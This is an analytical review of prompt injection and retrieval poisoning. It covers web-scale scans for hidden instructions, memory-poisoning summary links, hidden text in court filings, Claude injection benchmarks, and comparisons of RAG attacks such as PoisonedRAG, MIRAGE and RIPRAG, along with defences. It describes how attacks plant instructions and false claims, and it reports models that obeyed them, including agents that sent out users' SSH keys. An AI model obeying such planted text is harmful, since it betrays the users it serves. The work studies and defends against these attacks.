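Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 release for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then reviewed the matches and removed tutorials and news articles about the subject. That left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two databases of internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

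The true number is higher, because the search could miss unusual wording and languages other than English. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media.

The table sorts the instructions by apparent purpose. Some count under more than one.

| Purpose | Instructions | Sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
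| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

In the Common Crawl data, site operators wrote 80.6% of the instructions, and ordinary users wrote only 220 (1.8%), in comments and similar posts. Attackers who can only publish text are therefore rare in this survey, but it is missing social media sites, where one would expect to find more of them.

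About half of the instructions were in response headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. An answer system given only the page's text would never receive those instructions.

In April 2026 Google published a similar scan of Common Crawl. It found pranks, requests to add context to summaries, promotion, and attempts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts to steal data or delete files were crude, and many seemed to be experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many cases it found.

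Researchers at the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the instructions work by picking 100 different ones and asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. Closed commercial models followed the hidden instruction in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%), and small open models in 50 of 1,200 (4.2%).

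The page's format had a large effect on how often models followed the hidden instruction. Small models followed it 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, which lacks the formatting that hides the instruction from people and so gives the model fewer signs that it is suspicious. The rate was lower with richer formats, partly because long pages exceeded some models' limits and produced no usable summary. In six runs, a model identified the instruction as an attack and followed it anyway.

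These rates describe what people have already put on the web, including many pranks, and a skilled attacker would presumably do better. The test also used models without the tools and safeguards of a commercial product.

### Companies that want an assistant to remember them

Some companies have tried to promote themselves more directly than by planting favourable articles, using prompts meant to make AI assistants remember them as trustworthy. Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, and those notes can affect later answers. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding 50 such prompts from 31 companies by examining links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days.

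The attempts relied on links, often behind a button offering an AI summary of a company's web page. Clicking the link opened the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company favourably.

This attack differs from a planted page in two ways. It relies on a user's click rather than on a search finding the text. The instruction also arrives as if the user had typed it, so even a model that perfectly separated its user's requests from web pages could obey it. For that reason, it is not strictly indirect prompt injection, although Microsoft warns that instructions hidden in documents, emails or web pages can also alter an assistant's memory.

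All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor, and several prompts promoted sites that offer health or financial advice. Microsoft shows that companies tried this, but has much weaker evidence that it worked. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Microsoft doesn't say how many people clicked or whether any later recommendation changed. Its example of an executive who spends millions on the wrong cloud provider is hypothetical.

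If such an attempt works, the saved memory can affect any related conversation until the user finds and deletes it, even if no search ever returns the company's pages.

### White text in a court filing

Uploaded files can also carry hidden instructions. On 24 July 2026 a man representing himself in Connecticut's Superior Court filed a motion that contained tiny white text on a white background. According to the court's description, quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, the text directed any AI model reading the document to agree with the filing and help undo a clerk's decision against him.

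According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, a plaintiff hid instructions for AI systems in a court filing, but the court does not use AI to process documents, and a person working there caught the text. 404 Media downloaded the filings and found the hidden messages itself. The plaintiff added more to later filings, including jokes and a link to a SpongeBob scene.

Judge Walter Spader Jr. issued a decision on 6 August. He compared the hidden text to an improper private communication with the court, as Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* explains. The comparison fits well, because the other side can't answer an argument it can't see. According to *AI Advisory*, published by the security vendor JetStream, this appears to be the first documented attempt to manipulate a US court with hidden text.

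In an earlier case in Brazil, the court did use AI tools. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes how the court found invisible text in a petition instructing its AI systems not to challenge the document, and fined the two lawyers responsible. In both cases the instruction was in a file sent directly to its target, so neither case shows whether a search engine would have found it.

### How often current models obey

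AI companies publish safety test results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. The figures below come from Anthropic's cards for its Claude models, as reported in VentureBeat's article on Opus 4.6 and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. The general test comes from Gray Swan, a security firm.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
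| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.8% after 15 attempts |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.6% after 15 attempts |
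| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Browser agents | 0% across 129 scenarios |

An attack counts as successful here if the model followed the injected instruction. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was completely resistant in one setting but failed most of the time in another, so a single success rate is a poor measure of a model's overall resistance.

If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 86% of attacks would have succeeded by the tenth attempt and practically all by the 200th. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, which suggests that some attacks fail however often an attacker repeats them, while others succeed quickly.

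Opus 5's results from July are clearly better, and Anthropic counts resistance to injection in coding, computer and browser use among the model's largest safety gains. No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, but the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be up to about 2.3%. Real attackers can also design new attacks after a model is released.

Progress has been uneven across measures. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards became less effective at blocking injections, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable setbacks. But Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's test, so its setback probably appeared on a different test or in a comparison with another model.

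Anthropic has released newer models since July. In September, it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the external injection benchmark. The November card for the next version also covers injection in agents, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

These tests don't measure resistance to false claims. Opus 4.8 obeyed hidden instructions in 5.5% of cases after 15 attempts, but when Bi and colleagues showed the same model pages promoting invented brands, it endorsed the brand in 30% to 52% of runs. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the large gap makes sense. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions on web pages, since it rarely needs them, but they can't train it to ignore the claims there, because it searches the web to find them.

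Companies don't expect to eliminate injection either. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it isn't a problem one solves and moves on from.

### When the system can act

A false answer does harm only if somebody relies on it, and the user has a chance to notice the mistake first. An agent that can send email, run programs or spend money may act before anyone checks. Suppose that 10,000 agents read a page with a hidden instruction and 0.5% obey it. The 50 people affected get a strange summary if their agents can only write summaries, but they may lose private correspondence if the agents have access to their mailboxes.

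Chang and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on a group of cooperating agents running on GPT-4o, a model now several generations old. The user asked the agents to summarize emails on a common subject, and one of the emails contained a malicious instruction. In more than 80% of trials, the agents sent out the user's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers.

The assumption of direct access is also easier to defend for email than for web search, because any stranger can add to an inbox by sending a message. Chang and colleagues point to EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability that let attackers extract sensitive data with a poisoned email, without the user doing anything.

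Customer-support agents are another likely target because they may have access to customer records or payment systems. Khodayari and colleagues found that most instructions aimed at stealing data or running commands seemed to address such agents. They found few of these instructions, but one that succeeded could do far more harm than a thousand nonsensical summaries.

Google suggests that attackers have shown little interest so far because the attacks seemed difficult and because even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. More capable agents can carry out such actions reliably, and attackers can use their own agents to make the attacks easier. Google therefore expects more attempts, and more sophisticated ones.

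## How outside attacks compare with white-box attacks

None of the people who got false claims into ChatGPT, Perplexity or AI Overviews had access to those systems' internal parameters. Researchers can measure how much that access would help an attacker by attacking their own systems with and without it. In some of these tests, the black-box attack does more damage than the white-box one, even though the white-box attacker knows more.

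### Who counts as a black-box attacker

*The RAG Paradox* shows how loosely researchers use the term "white-box". In an early version, Choi and colleagues listed PoisonedRAG as a white-box attack, but in the final version they used a black-box variant of it as a baseline. PoisonedRAG has two variants, but the definition of white-box had also changed. The early version treated knowledge of the user's question as inside information, so it classed even an attack that never touched the retriever's parameters as white-box. The attack in the final version would also be white-box by that definition, because it starts from known questions.

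Three attacks from 2026 are all black-box according to their inventors, but they require quite different things.

In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who plants one document and never contacts the target system. The attacker alters a genuine document, such as a medical paper, then revises it with guidance from a stand-in retriever and a stand-in language model. Since the attacker doesn't know how users will phrase their questions, a language model invents questions that different kinds of reader might ask.

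The attacker in *RIPRAG* (Xi, Lv and colleagues, 2026) knows the question but nothing about the system's components. They add a text, ask the question, and check whether the system gives the false answer. A small language model writes the texts and uses these results to improve through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

Sui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *CtrlRAG*, also revise a text by trial and error, but they watch the list of retrieved documents instead of the answer. If the system shows that list in order, an attacker can tell which of two versions ranks higher. A more restricted variant uses only whether a text appeared in the list. The conference abstract gives no success rates.

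In a fourth study, *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ran the same attack with and without access to the target's retriever. They call the setting with access white-box, although the generator, GPT-4o, was closed in both.

| Attack | Knows the question | Queries the target | Sees retrieved documents | Stand-in models | Texts planted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
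| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Yes | No | No | No | 5 per question |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Yes | No | No | Not needed, has the retriever itself | 5 per question |
| Choi and colleagues, early version | No | To learn which sites it uses | Only where they come from | No | A share of the whole collection |
| Choi and colleagues, final version | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 5 per question |
| Li and colleagues, black-box | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the main test | Retriever and generator | 5 per question |
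| Chen and colleagues | Only the fact or document it concerns | No | No | Retriever and generator | 1 |
| Xi and colleagues | Yes | Many times | No | No | 1 or 3 per question |
| Sui and colleagues | Yes | Many times | Yes, usually in order | No | 1, plus trial versions |
| Liu and colleagues, live test | Yes, they wrote it | Daily for a week | Only cited pages | No | 9 per topic |

In the laboratory tests, all of these attackers write directly into the collection. Liu and colleagues had to publish on the web and wait, as did Choi and colleagues in their separate live tests.

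In their own audit of 13 attacks and six kinds of access, Chen and colleagues list MIRAGE as the only attack that needs none of the six. But the audit doesn't count the genuine document that the attacker starts from, or knowledge of the fact that the user will ask about. In the paper's main test, the attacker chooses a fact and the test question then asks about it. The attacker therefore knows what the user wants to find out, though not how the user will word it, and that is most of the content of a short factual question.

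### Results for MIRAGE and RIPRAG

Chen and colleagues tested MIRAGE on biomedical papers (BioASQ), financial reports (FinQA) and documents about news events (TiEBe). These documents are much longer than the passages in the usual test collections, so a false claim has more text to compete with. The researchers ran 1,000 trials per collection. In each trial, they added one altered document, asked a question the attacker had not seen, and then removed the document. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers.

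The paper's success rates cover only the trials in which the retriever selected the altered document. The last column below multiplies each success rate by the retrieval rate to give the success rate across all trials.

| Collection | Attacker's target | Document among the top five | False claim in the answer, once retrieved | False claim in the answer, all trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
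| BioASQ | One fact | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| FinQA | One fact | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| TiEBe | One fact | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| BioASQ | Whole document | 40.2% | 46.8% | 18.8% |
| FinQA | Whole document | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17.3% |
| TiEBe | Whole document | 89.7% | 17.5% | 15.7% |

The three lower rows are closer to the paper's threat model, in which the attacker doesn't know which of a document's facts a user will ask about. In these rows, MIRAGE succeeded in less than a fifth of trials. By the same calculation, black-box PoisonedRAG, limited to one document and given MIRAGE's invented questions, reached 8.5%, 16.8% and 11.8%. MIRAGE's advantage is therefore clear on BioASQ and tiny on FinQA.

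Chen and colleagues gave the white-box methods gradients only from stand-in models, to put them on equal terms with MIRAGE. One of these methods, GCG, which tunes a text to make the generator produce a chosen answer, almost never got its text retrieved. This result is only weak evidence of what GCG could do with access to the real system.

Xi and colleagues tested RIPRAG on the three collections that PoisonedRAG used. The generators were three small open models and the much larger DeepSeek V3.2, and each received ten retrieved passages instead of five. With a hybrid retriever and a single planted text, RIPRAG made the system give the attacker's chosen false answer for 49–100% of questions, compared with 15–59% for black-box PoisonedRAG. RIPRAG's success rate was lowest against DeepSeek, at 49–55%.

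Much of this gain comes from repeated attempts. Xi and colleagues also tested a cruder method that simply told the writing model whether its last attempt had worked. On the three small models, this method had success rates of 33–73%, compared with 58–100% for RIPRAG. Some of RIPRAG's texts also contained instructions to the model, so part of its success comes from prompt injection rather than false evidence.

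The attack was cheap, at about $0.70 per instance against DeepSeek, but only because the researchers could change the collection at will. The researchers acknowledge that so much interaction may be impractical against a system that limits or monitors its users. On the web, an attacker would also have to wait for a crawler to pick up each new version. If that took a day, 200 attempts would take more than six months.

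### What gradients tell an attacker

A white-box attacker who has the retriever can do better than trial and error. The gradient of a dense retriever's score shows how much the score would rise or fall if the numbers behind each word in the document changed slightly. HotFlip, a method from 2018, uses the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing one word with another:

change in score ≈ (numbers for the new word − numbers for the old word) · gradient

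Suppose each word is represented by only two numbers, a replacement raises both by 0.5, and the gradient at that position is (0.4, −0.2). The score should then rise by about 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The gradient makes white-box attacks faster. A typical retriever has a vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word fragments, so testing each of them in every position of a 100-word text would take 3 million runs. The gradient roughly estimates the effect of every replacement at once, so the attacker has to test only the most promising ones.

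However, the retriever's gradient contains no information about the generator. It can show that a word would bring a text closer to the question, but not whether GPT-4o would base its answer on the text. The replacements also tend to produce gibberish, because the method chooses words by their effect on similarity and ignores their meaning. A sparse retriever, which counts shared words, has no such gradient. To include one in their comparison, Choi and colleagues had to reuse texts tuned on a dense retriever.

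PoisonedRAG's white-box version applies HotFlip to the part of the text meant to get it retrieved. In Zou and colleagues' own tests, it did about as well as the black-box version, whose texts already made up nearly all of those retrieved, so using gradients could add very little.

### Retrieved more often, believed less

The offline tests in *The RAG Paradox* compare the two kinds of attack more directly. Choi and colleagues used 3,452 questions from Natural Questions, 7,405 from HotpotQA and 1,272 from MedQA, which has multiple-choice medical exam questions. Each attack planted five texts per question, and GPT-4o answered from the top five passages. These are the results with Contriever, the dense retriever PoisonedRAG used. "Planted" is the average number of planted texts among the top five passages, and accuracy is the share of responses that contained the correct answer.

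| Attack | Natural Questions: planted | Natural Questions: accuracy | HotpotQA: planted | HotpotQA: accuracy | MedQA: planted | MedQA: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49.5% | – | 46.6% | – | 83.7% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 4.84 | 33.9% | 5.00 | 19.4% | 5.00 | 82.9% |
| HotFlip, white-box | 4.89 | 21.6% | 5.00 | 12.4% | 5.00 | 76.7% |
| *The RAG Paradox*, black-box | 3.66 | 16.6% | 4.93 | 4.2% | 3.90 | 42.5% |

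The pattern is the same with the other three retrievers. In all 12 combinations of retriever and collection, HotFlip's texts took more of the five places, but the black-box texts from *The RAG Paradox* lowered accuracy more.

The contrast is largest on MedQA. HotFlip's texts filled all five places, leaving GPT-4o no genuine passage to consult, but its accuracy fell by only 7 points. The black-box texts left room for about one genuine passage and lowered its accuracy by 41 points. GPT-4o presumably learned a lot of medicine in training and can often answer an exam question without help. A text has to overcome that knowledge to mislead it, and filling all five places doesn't seem to be enough.

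Like CorruptRAG's texts, the black-box texts were written to dispute the correct answer as well as state a false one. That probably matters more to an attack's success than how naturally its texts read. GPT-4 rated these texts 4.8 out of 5 for naturalness on Natural Questions and HotFlip's only 2.2, but black-box PoisonedRAG's texts scored 4.3 and did less damage than HotFlip's.

Other studies disagree about which version of PoisonedRAG is stronger. In the table above, the white-box version is clearly stronger. Li and colleagues found the opposite when they tested 100 questions from Natural Questions, also with GPT-4o and Contriever. The black-box version lowered accuracy from 82% to between 50% and 74%, depending on which model wrote the texts. With the white-box version, accuracy was 83%, even though its passages always scored closer to the question than the genuine ones.

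Xi and colleagues also ran HotFlip with gradients from Contriever. They call this a "fake white-box" attack because the attacker is guessing which retriever the target uses. But in their simpler setup, the target did use Contriever, followed by a reranker, so the attacker had the right gradients. HotFlip still did worse there than black-box PoisonedRAG in 17 of 24 comparisons.

These studies used different generators, writing models and measures of success. Together they make it hard to argue that access to the retriever reliably helps the attacks researchers have tried.

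### Knowing more can't make the best attack worse

It would be wrong to conclude that black-box attackers are more dangerous than white-box ones. An attacker who has the parameters can ignore them and do exactly what the black-box attacker does. If B is the set of texts that a black-box attacker could come up with, W the set for a white-box attacker, and S(t) the success of text t, then W includes everything in B, and

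max S(t) over W ≥ max S(t) over B

This assumes that both attackers have the same target, number of texts and time to search. The experiments don't contradict it, because they compare particular methods rather than the best possible ones. HotFlip uses the white-box attacker's extra knowledge only to help the text get retrieved, which the simpler texts mostly achieved already, and not to make it more convincing.

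A fairer test of how much access helps would keep the attack the same and change only the access. Li and colleagues come close to this by running their attack with four writing models on three sets of 100 questions, which gives 12 pairs of results with and without access to the retriever. Access raised the share of planted passages that beat the genuine ones from 82% to 98% on average. But GPT-4o's accuracy went from 50.7% to 48.4%, and it fell in only six of the 12 pairs. With 100 questions per test, a difference of two points could easily be due to chance.

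Part of the reason is that substitutes for the target's retriever work well. Li and colleagues used a freely available model that measures similarity in meaning, and most of their passages still outranked the genuine ones. Chen and colleagues found that texts tuned on one company's retriever reached the top five results of another's in about 75% of trials. Keeping a retriever secret therefore offers limited protection if public models represent text similarly.

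On MedQA, the black-box attack lowered the system's score by 41 points, while HotFlip, which requires inside access, lowered it by 7. A developer who tested the system's security with only HotFlip might wrongly conclude that outsiders could do no more damage than that. A white-box test sets an upper limit on what outsiders can do only if it includes the best possible white-box attack, and nobody knows which attack that is.

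### Successes on questions the system already got wrong

The accuracy figures are a better guide to the damage than the success rates reported with them. Choi and colleagues count an attack as successful if the retriever selects at least one planted text and the answer doesn't contain the correct one:

success rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[planted text retrieved for question i and correct answer missing]

The attack success rate includes questions that the system would have got wrong anyway. On Natural Questions with Contriever, the attack succeeded on 81.8% of questions. But GPT-4o answered only 49.5% of them correctly before the attack, so at least 32.3% of all questions count as successes even though the system already got them wrong. The attack lowered accuracy by 32.9 points, about two-thirds of the original 49.5%.

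Vec2Text, another attack in the same table, shows the problem clearly. It turns a question's list of numbers back into text, which produces passages that resemble the question and often make little sense. With the sparse retriever, GPT-4o's accuracy on Natural Questions rose slightly under this attack, from 48.0% to 49.4%, yet the attack has a success rate of 47.0%.

The distortion is smaller where the system is accurate before the attack. On MedQA with Contriever, black-box PoisonedRAG lowered accuracy by less than one point and had a success rate of 17.1%, which is the share of questions that GPT-4o got wrong. Zou and colleagues' measure for PoisonedRAG mostly avoids the problem because it counts only one particular false answer as a success, and a system is unlikely to give that answer by accident.

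### What each piece of information is worth

Several papers repeat their tests with one kind of information withheld from the attacker. The results suggest which assumptions in the first table matter most.

| Information removed | Study | Effect on the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The retriever's parameters | Li and colleagues | Accuracy 2 points higher on average |
| The retrieved documents | Choi and colleagues | Accuracy at most 3 points higher |
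| The retrieved documents | Li and colleagues | Accuracy 7 points higher on average |
| Feedback on earlier attempts | Xi and colleagues | False answer for 6 to 58 points fewer questions |
| Which fact the user will ask about | Chen and colleagues | False claim in 40 to 78 points fewer trials |

The measures differ, so only the large gaps mean much. The second row fits poorly with the central idea of *The RAG Paradox*, that answer systems help attackers by showing their sources. When Choi and colleagues skipped the step that studies the retrieved documents, their attack worked almost as well. But this tests only whether the documents help an attacker write the text. Visible sources also show an outsider where to publish, which doesn't matter in an experiment that puts the text straight into the collection.

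Feedback helped much more on some collections than on others. Without it, RIPRAG's success rate fell from 82% to 76% on HotpotQA, from 72% to 48% on Natural Questions and from 78% to 20% on MS-MARCO. Feedback also did little by itself. When Xi and colleagues stopped rewarding the writing model for staying close to the question and rewarded only successful attacks, the success rate fell to between 6% and 24%. Early attempts hardly ever worked, so the model had almost nothing to learn from.

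The last row has the largest effect, but it combines two differences. A document that targets every fact in its source also has to cover more material than one devoted to a single fact.

The early version of *The RAG Paradox* tested an attacker with even less information, who had no particular questions to target. Choi and colleagues wrote distorted versions of a random share of the documents in a collection and added them to the originals. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, accuracy mostly fell by only 2% to 5%. The exceptions were falls of about 10% on Natural Questions with the sparse retriever and nearly 21% on HotpotQA with Contriever.

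In the final version, which used known questions and five texts for each, the same model's accuracy on these two collections fell by 32 to 38 points with those retrievers. The attacker's knowledge of the questions can't explain all of that difference, because the texts had changed too. The early texts reversed statements and swapped names at random, so many of them probably contained nothing a model would accept as an answer. The final texts were written to support a specific false answer.

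The untargeted attack also takes far more work. One per cent of the Natural Questions collection is about 27,000 documents, most of which would never come up for any question a user asked. The targeted attack needs five texts for a question the attacker cares about.

The exact wording of the question matters much less than its subject. Choi and colleagues planted the texts and then paraphrased the questions. On Natural Questions with Contriever, Llama's accuracy under attack was 8.6% for the paraphrased questions and 6.1% for the originals. Without an attack, paraphrasing lowered accuracy from 40.3% to 32.9%, so the new questions were somewhat harder.

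Some real attackers can easily predict what users will ask about. A fraudster who plants a false support number for an airline can be sure that customers will ask for the airline's phone number, and can guess most of the wordings. Someone who wants to shift answers about a war in general has to cover thousands of possible questions, and is closer to the untargeted attacker in the early paper.

### From test collections to ChatGPT

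Outside researchers can't run white-box attacks on ChatGPT or AI Overviews because they don't have the models' parameters. OpenAI and Google could, but until one of them publishes such a test, the size of the gap between white-box and outside attacks on a commercial product is a guess based on experiments with open retrievers, mostly paired with generators that are now several generations old.

The guess is weakest for retrieval. The FinQA collection held only about 2,000 documents, and none of these experiments includes signals such as a site's reputation. Knowing how a commercial product weighs those signals might help an attacker much more than a gradient from Contriever. MIRAGE still worked when Chen and colleagues added a sparse retriever or a reranker, with retrieval falling by no more than about 3 points, but both score only the text.

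The ranking of attacks could also change when people read the planted text. Moderators and readers may remove HotFlip's broken sentences from Reddit or Wikipedia before a crawler collects them, while a fluent false claim could stay up for months. In laboratory tests, nobody reads the collection or removes text from it, which gives HotFlip an advantage.

Live results vary too much to establish small differences between methods. In the early version of *The RAG Paradox* (Choi et al.), ChatGPT's accuracy on invented people fell from 100% to 5%, whereas in the final version it fell to 40%. Perplexity's accuracy on rare species fell to 85% in the early version and to 30% in the final one. The planted texts, the invented people and the instructions to the chatbots all changed between versions. In the early test, the researchers told the chatbots to compare sources and prefer reliable ones. These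 differences between versions are larger than most of the gaps between attacks in the offline tables.

Chen and colleagues tested MIRAGE on GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, but they added their staged news site to the pages the model could choose from, so the test covers only adoption. For a question about a plane crash in Pennsylvania, GPT-5 identified a contradiction between the staged site and Reuters. It chose the staged site because that site cited official documents, which did not exist, and it discounted the Reuters report as an early account. Chen and colleagues describe two such cases and give no success rate, and they did not test GPT-5 with text from any other attack.

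## Defences tested and adopted

Defenders can intervene when a platform hosts the planted text, when a search system selects it, when a model reads it, and when a person decides whether to believe the answer. Researchers have measured defences mostly on small open systems, while the companies that run the large products have published new rules but few results.

### Moderators and volunteer editors

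The moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community for people who experiment on their own health, banned all discussion of peptides because sellers were posting too much fake material. One moderator gave 404 Media an example. Someone who seemed to be an ordinary member asked for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses, then added a link to the app once the thread had attracted comments. The moderator, who believes the app's makers were behind the post and that bots wrote some of the comments, eventually deleted the thread.

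A ban on all discussion of peptides is easy to enforce because moderators don't have to judge who is sincere, but it also silences members with real questions. A similar ban would make little sense on forums that exist to share recommendations, such as those about restaurants.

Reddit warns marketers that attempts to gain visibility in chatbots can backfire if users notice them. Its statement includes no figures on how many planted comments Reddit removes or how long they stay up, so it is impossible to tell how much its moderation reduces exposure.

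Communities also differ in how well they moderate. Research cited in the Cornell study by Zhang and colleagues found more correction of misinformation in Reddit communities with well-established institutions, while some others consistently upvoted unreliable material. Wikipedia's editors have taken steps against AI-generated text, according to 404 Media, but volunteers can miss even large hoaxes. One editor of the Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, and nobody noticed for over a decade, until 2022, because few readers knew enough about the subjects to object. Volunteer checking is probably weakest on obscure subjects, where an answer system also has the fewest other sources.

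Hal Triedman, a co-author of the Cornell study, said biometric checks on people who post comments were one technical option, but did not recommend them. Such checks would stop some bots, but not people paid to post. They would also deter honest users who want to ask anonymously about a drug or a divorce.

### Google extends its spam policy

Google's spam policies used to define spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate Search "into ranking content highly", according to Search Engine Land. In May 2026 Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition. In its changelog, *Latest documentation updates*, Google calls this a clarification that the policies apply to all of Search.

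Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. An offending site may rank lower or disappear from the results. Since April, Google's reviewers may also penalise a site based on spam reports from the public. In July, Google added a guideline on fake reviews and undisclosed paid reviews.

These penalties work best against people who own the offending site. The scraping policy, for example, covers sites that republish other people's content without adding anything, which fairly describes the Pravda network. A planted comment is harder to penalise because it is on someone else's page. If Google removed a useful Reddit thread over one comment, it would also penalise everyone who had written there honestly.

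Google has a separate policy against placing outside material on a site mainly to exploit that site's reputation, but it generally exempts forums and comment sections. The policy also says that Google generally presumes a new page to be as good as the rest of its domain. This is fair to an honest newcomer on a good forum, but it may also give a stranger's post a reputation that others earned. This could partly explain why articles on often-cited sites showed up first in all five pairs in the live test by Liu and colleagues.

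In the European Economic Area, Google may instead rank the outside material separately from the rest of the site. If it also ranked individual forum communities separately, a well-moderated one could earn more trust than a neglected one on the same domain.

Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* notes that Google hasn't said how it will enforce the rule on AI answers, and that sites have no dashboard showing whether an AI answer used their pages. An honest business would therefore struggle to notice that a competitor's planted comment had displaced it.

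### Signs that enforcement works

Google released spam updates in June and August 2026. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) relays reports that the August update mainly caught mass-produced AI text.

Lily Ray, the consultant behind the fake core update, found that AI Overviews now cite 38% fewer lists in which a company ranks itself first (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). This is the most specific result, and the best available sign that a live product has become harder to manipulate. However, a comparison over time can't separate the effect of the spam policy from that of other changes to AI Overviews, and most of the citations remain.

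Rijo also reports that 83% of AI answers that use such a page don't mention the brand that published it. Without a figure for brands that don't rank themselves, this is not evidence of a defence, because such omissions may be normal. In the Chinese systems that Zhen and colleagues studied, only 8.3% of the brands named in an answer's cited pages appeared in the answer. A brand mentioned in 17% of the answers that use its page may therefore be doing better than most, though the comparison is rough because the products and methods differ.

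Google's John Mueller said in an October interview that the company's systems will eventually catch up with such lists, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*. Google wants to discourage the practice, and its forecast implies that the systems haven't fully caught up yet.

### Blocking what users wrote

An operator can also block sites where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Co-STORM, one of their three research systems, by blocking eight domains, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. They ran all 176 questions with and without the block.

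Blocking reduced the average number of pages retrieved per question from 12.5 to 10.2, and the average number of citations from 14.9 to 12.9. Co-STORM did not run extra searches to replace the missing pages. A 7-billion-parameter model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The average grade fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

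Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that blocking stops the attack but degrades the reports. They don't report an attack success rate with the block in place, but it must be zero for comments on the blocked sites, because the system never receives them. The evidence that the reports get worse is weaker, because their grades fell by only 0.04 points. Zhang and colleagues argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and don't capture the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible, particularly for a question about cancelling an internet contract, where a customer who has done it may know things that aren't on the company's help page. But to show that the reports got worse, they would need readers who could judge whether the advice was useful.

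A list of eight domains also misses most of the places where outsiders can publish. It would not have stopped Germain's hot-dog ranking, which was on his own website. A broader block would remove many more sources. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which outsiders could easily change 7% to 30% of the sources that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash cited.

### The cost to new and minority voices

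A system can give established sites more weight instead of blocking open ones. RAGRank, for example, adds signals of a source's authority to the retrieval score, according to the survey by Tran and colleagues.

Suppose 200 little-known sites discuss a subject and 10 of them carry planted text. A rule that pushes all 200 down the ranking keeps out those 10, but also the 190 honest ones. The honest sites might include one by the first patient to describe a side effect, or one by a local reporter covering a story that national papers have ignored. A new site also can't easily build a reputation if answer systems never show it.

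Authority is also a poor substitute for accuracy where a government controls the press, because the established outlets there may be spreading propaganda. The companies that would judge authority also have their own interests. Search Engine Journal cites tracking by the marketing company SE Ranking in which up to about a fifth of the citations in Google's AI Mode went to Google's own properties.

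An authority rule, which makes the system ignore all but official sources, seems much easier to justify for contact details and official forms than for opinions and experiences. An airline's own website is the right source for its support number, so ignoring every other site would stop most false numbers without excluding minority voices. For questions about the side effects of a new drug, or about a protest that state media won't report, the same rule could exclude the only people who know what happened.

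Google has also started letting users choose preferred sources for AI Overviews and AI Mode. This lets a reader favour a small local paper over a national one, but it doesn't help a good site the reader has never heard of.

### Relevance, confidence and fluency

A system can still rank a planted text lower, ignore it or discard it after retrieving it. In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi and colleagues tested two such defences with Llama 3.1 8B as the generator. Their reranker compared the top 50 documents in a kind of tournament and kept the best five. Their confidence check was meant to detect when the retrieved documents didn't improve the answer and leave them out.

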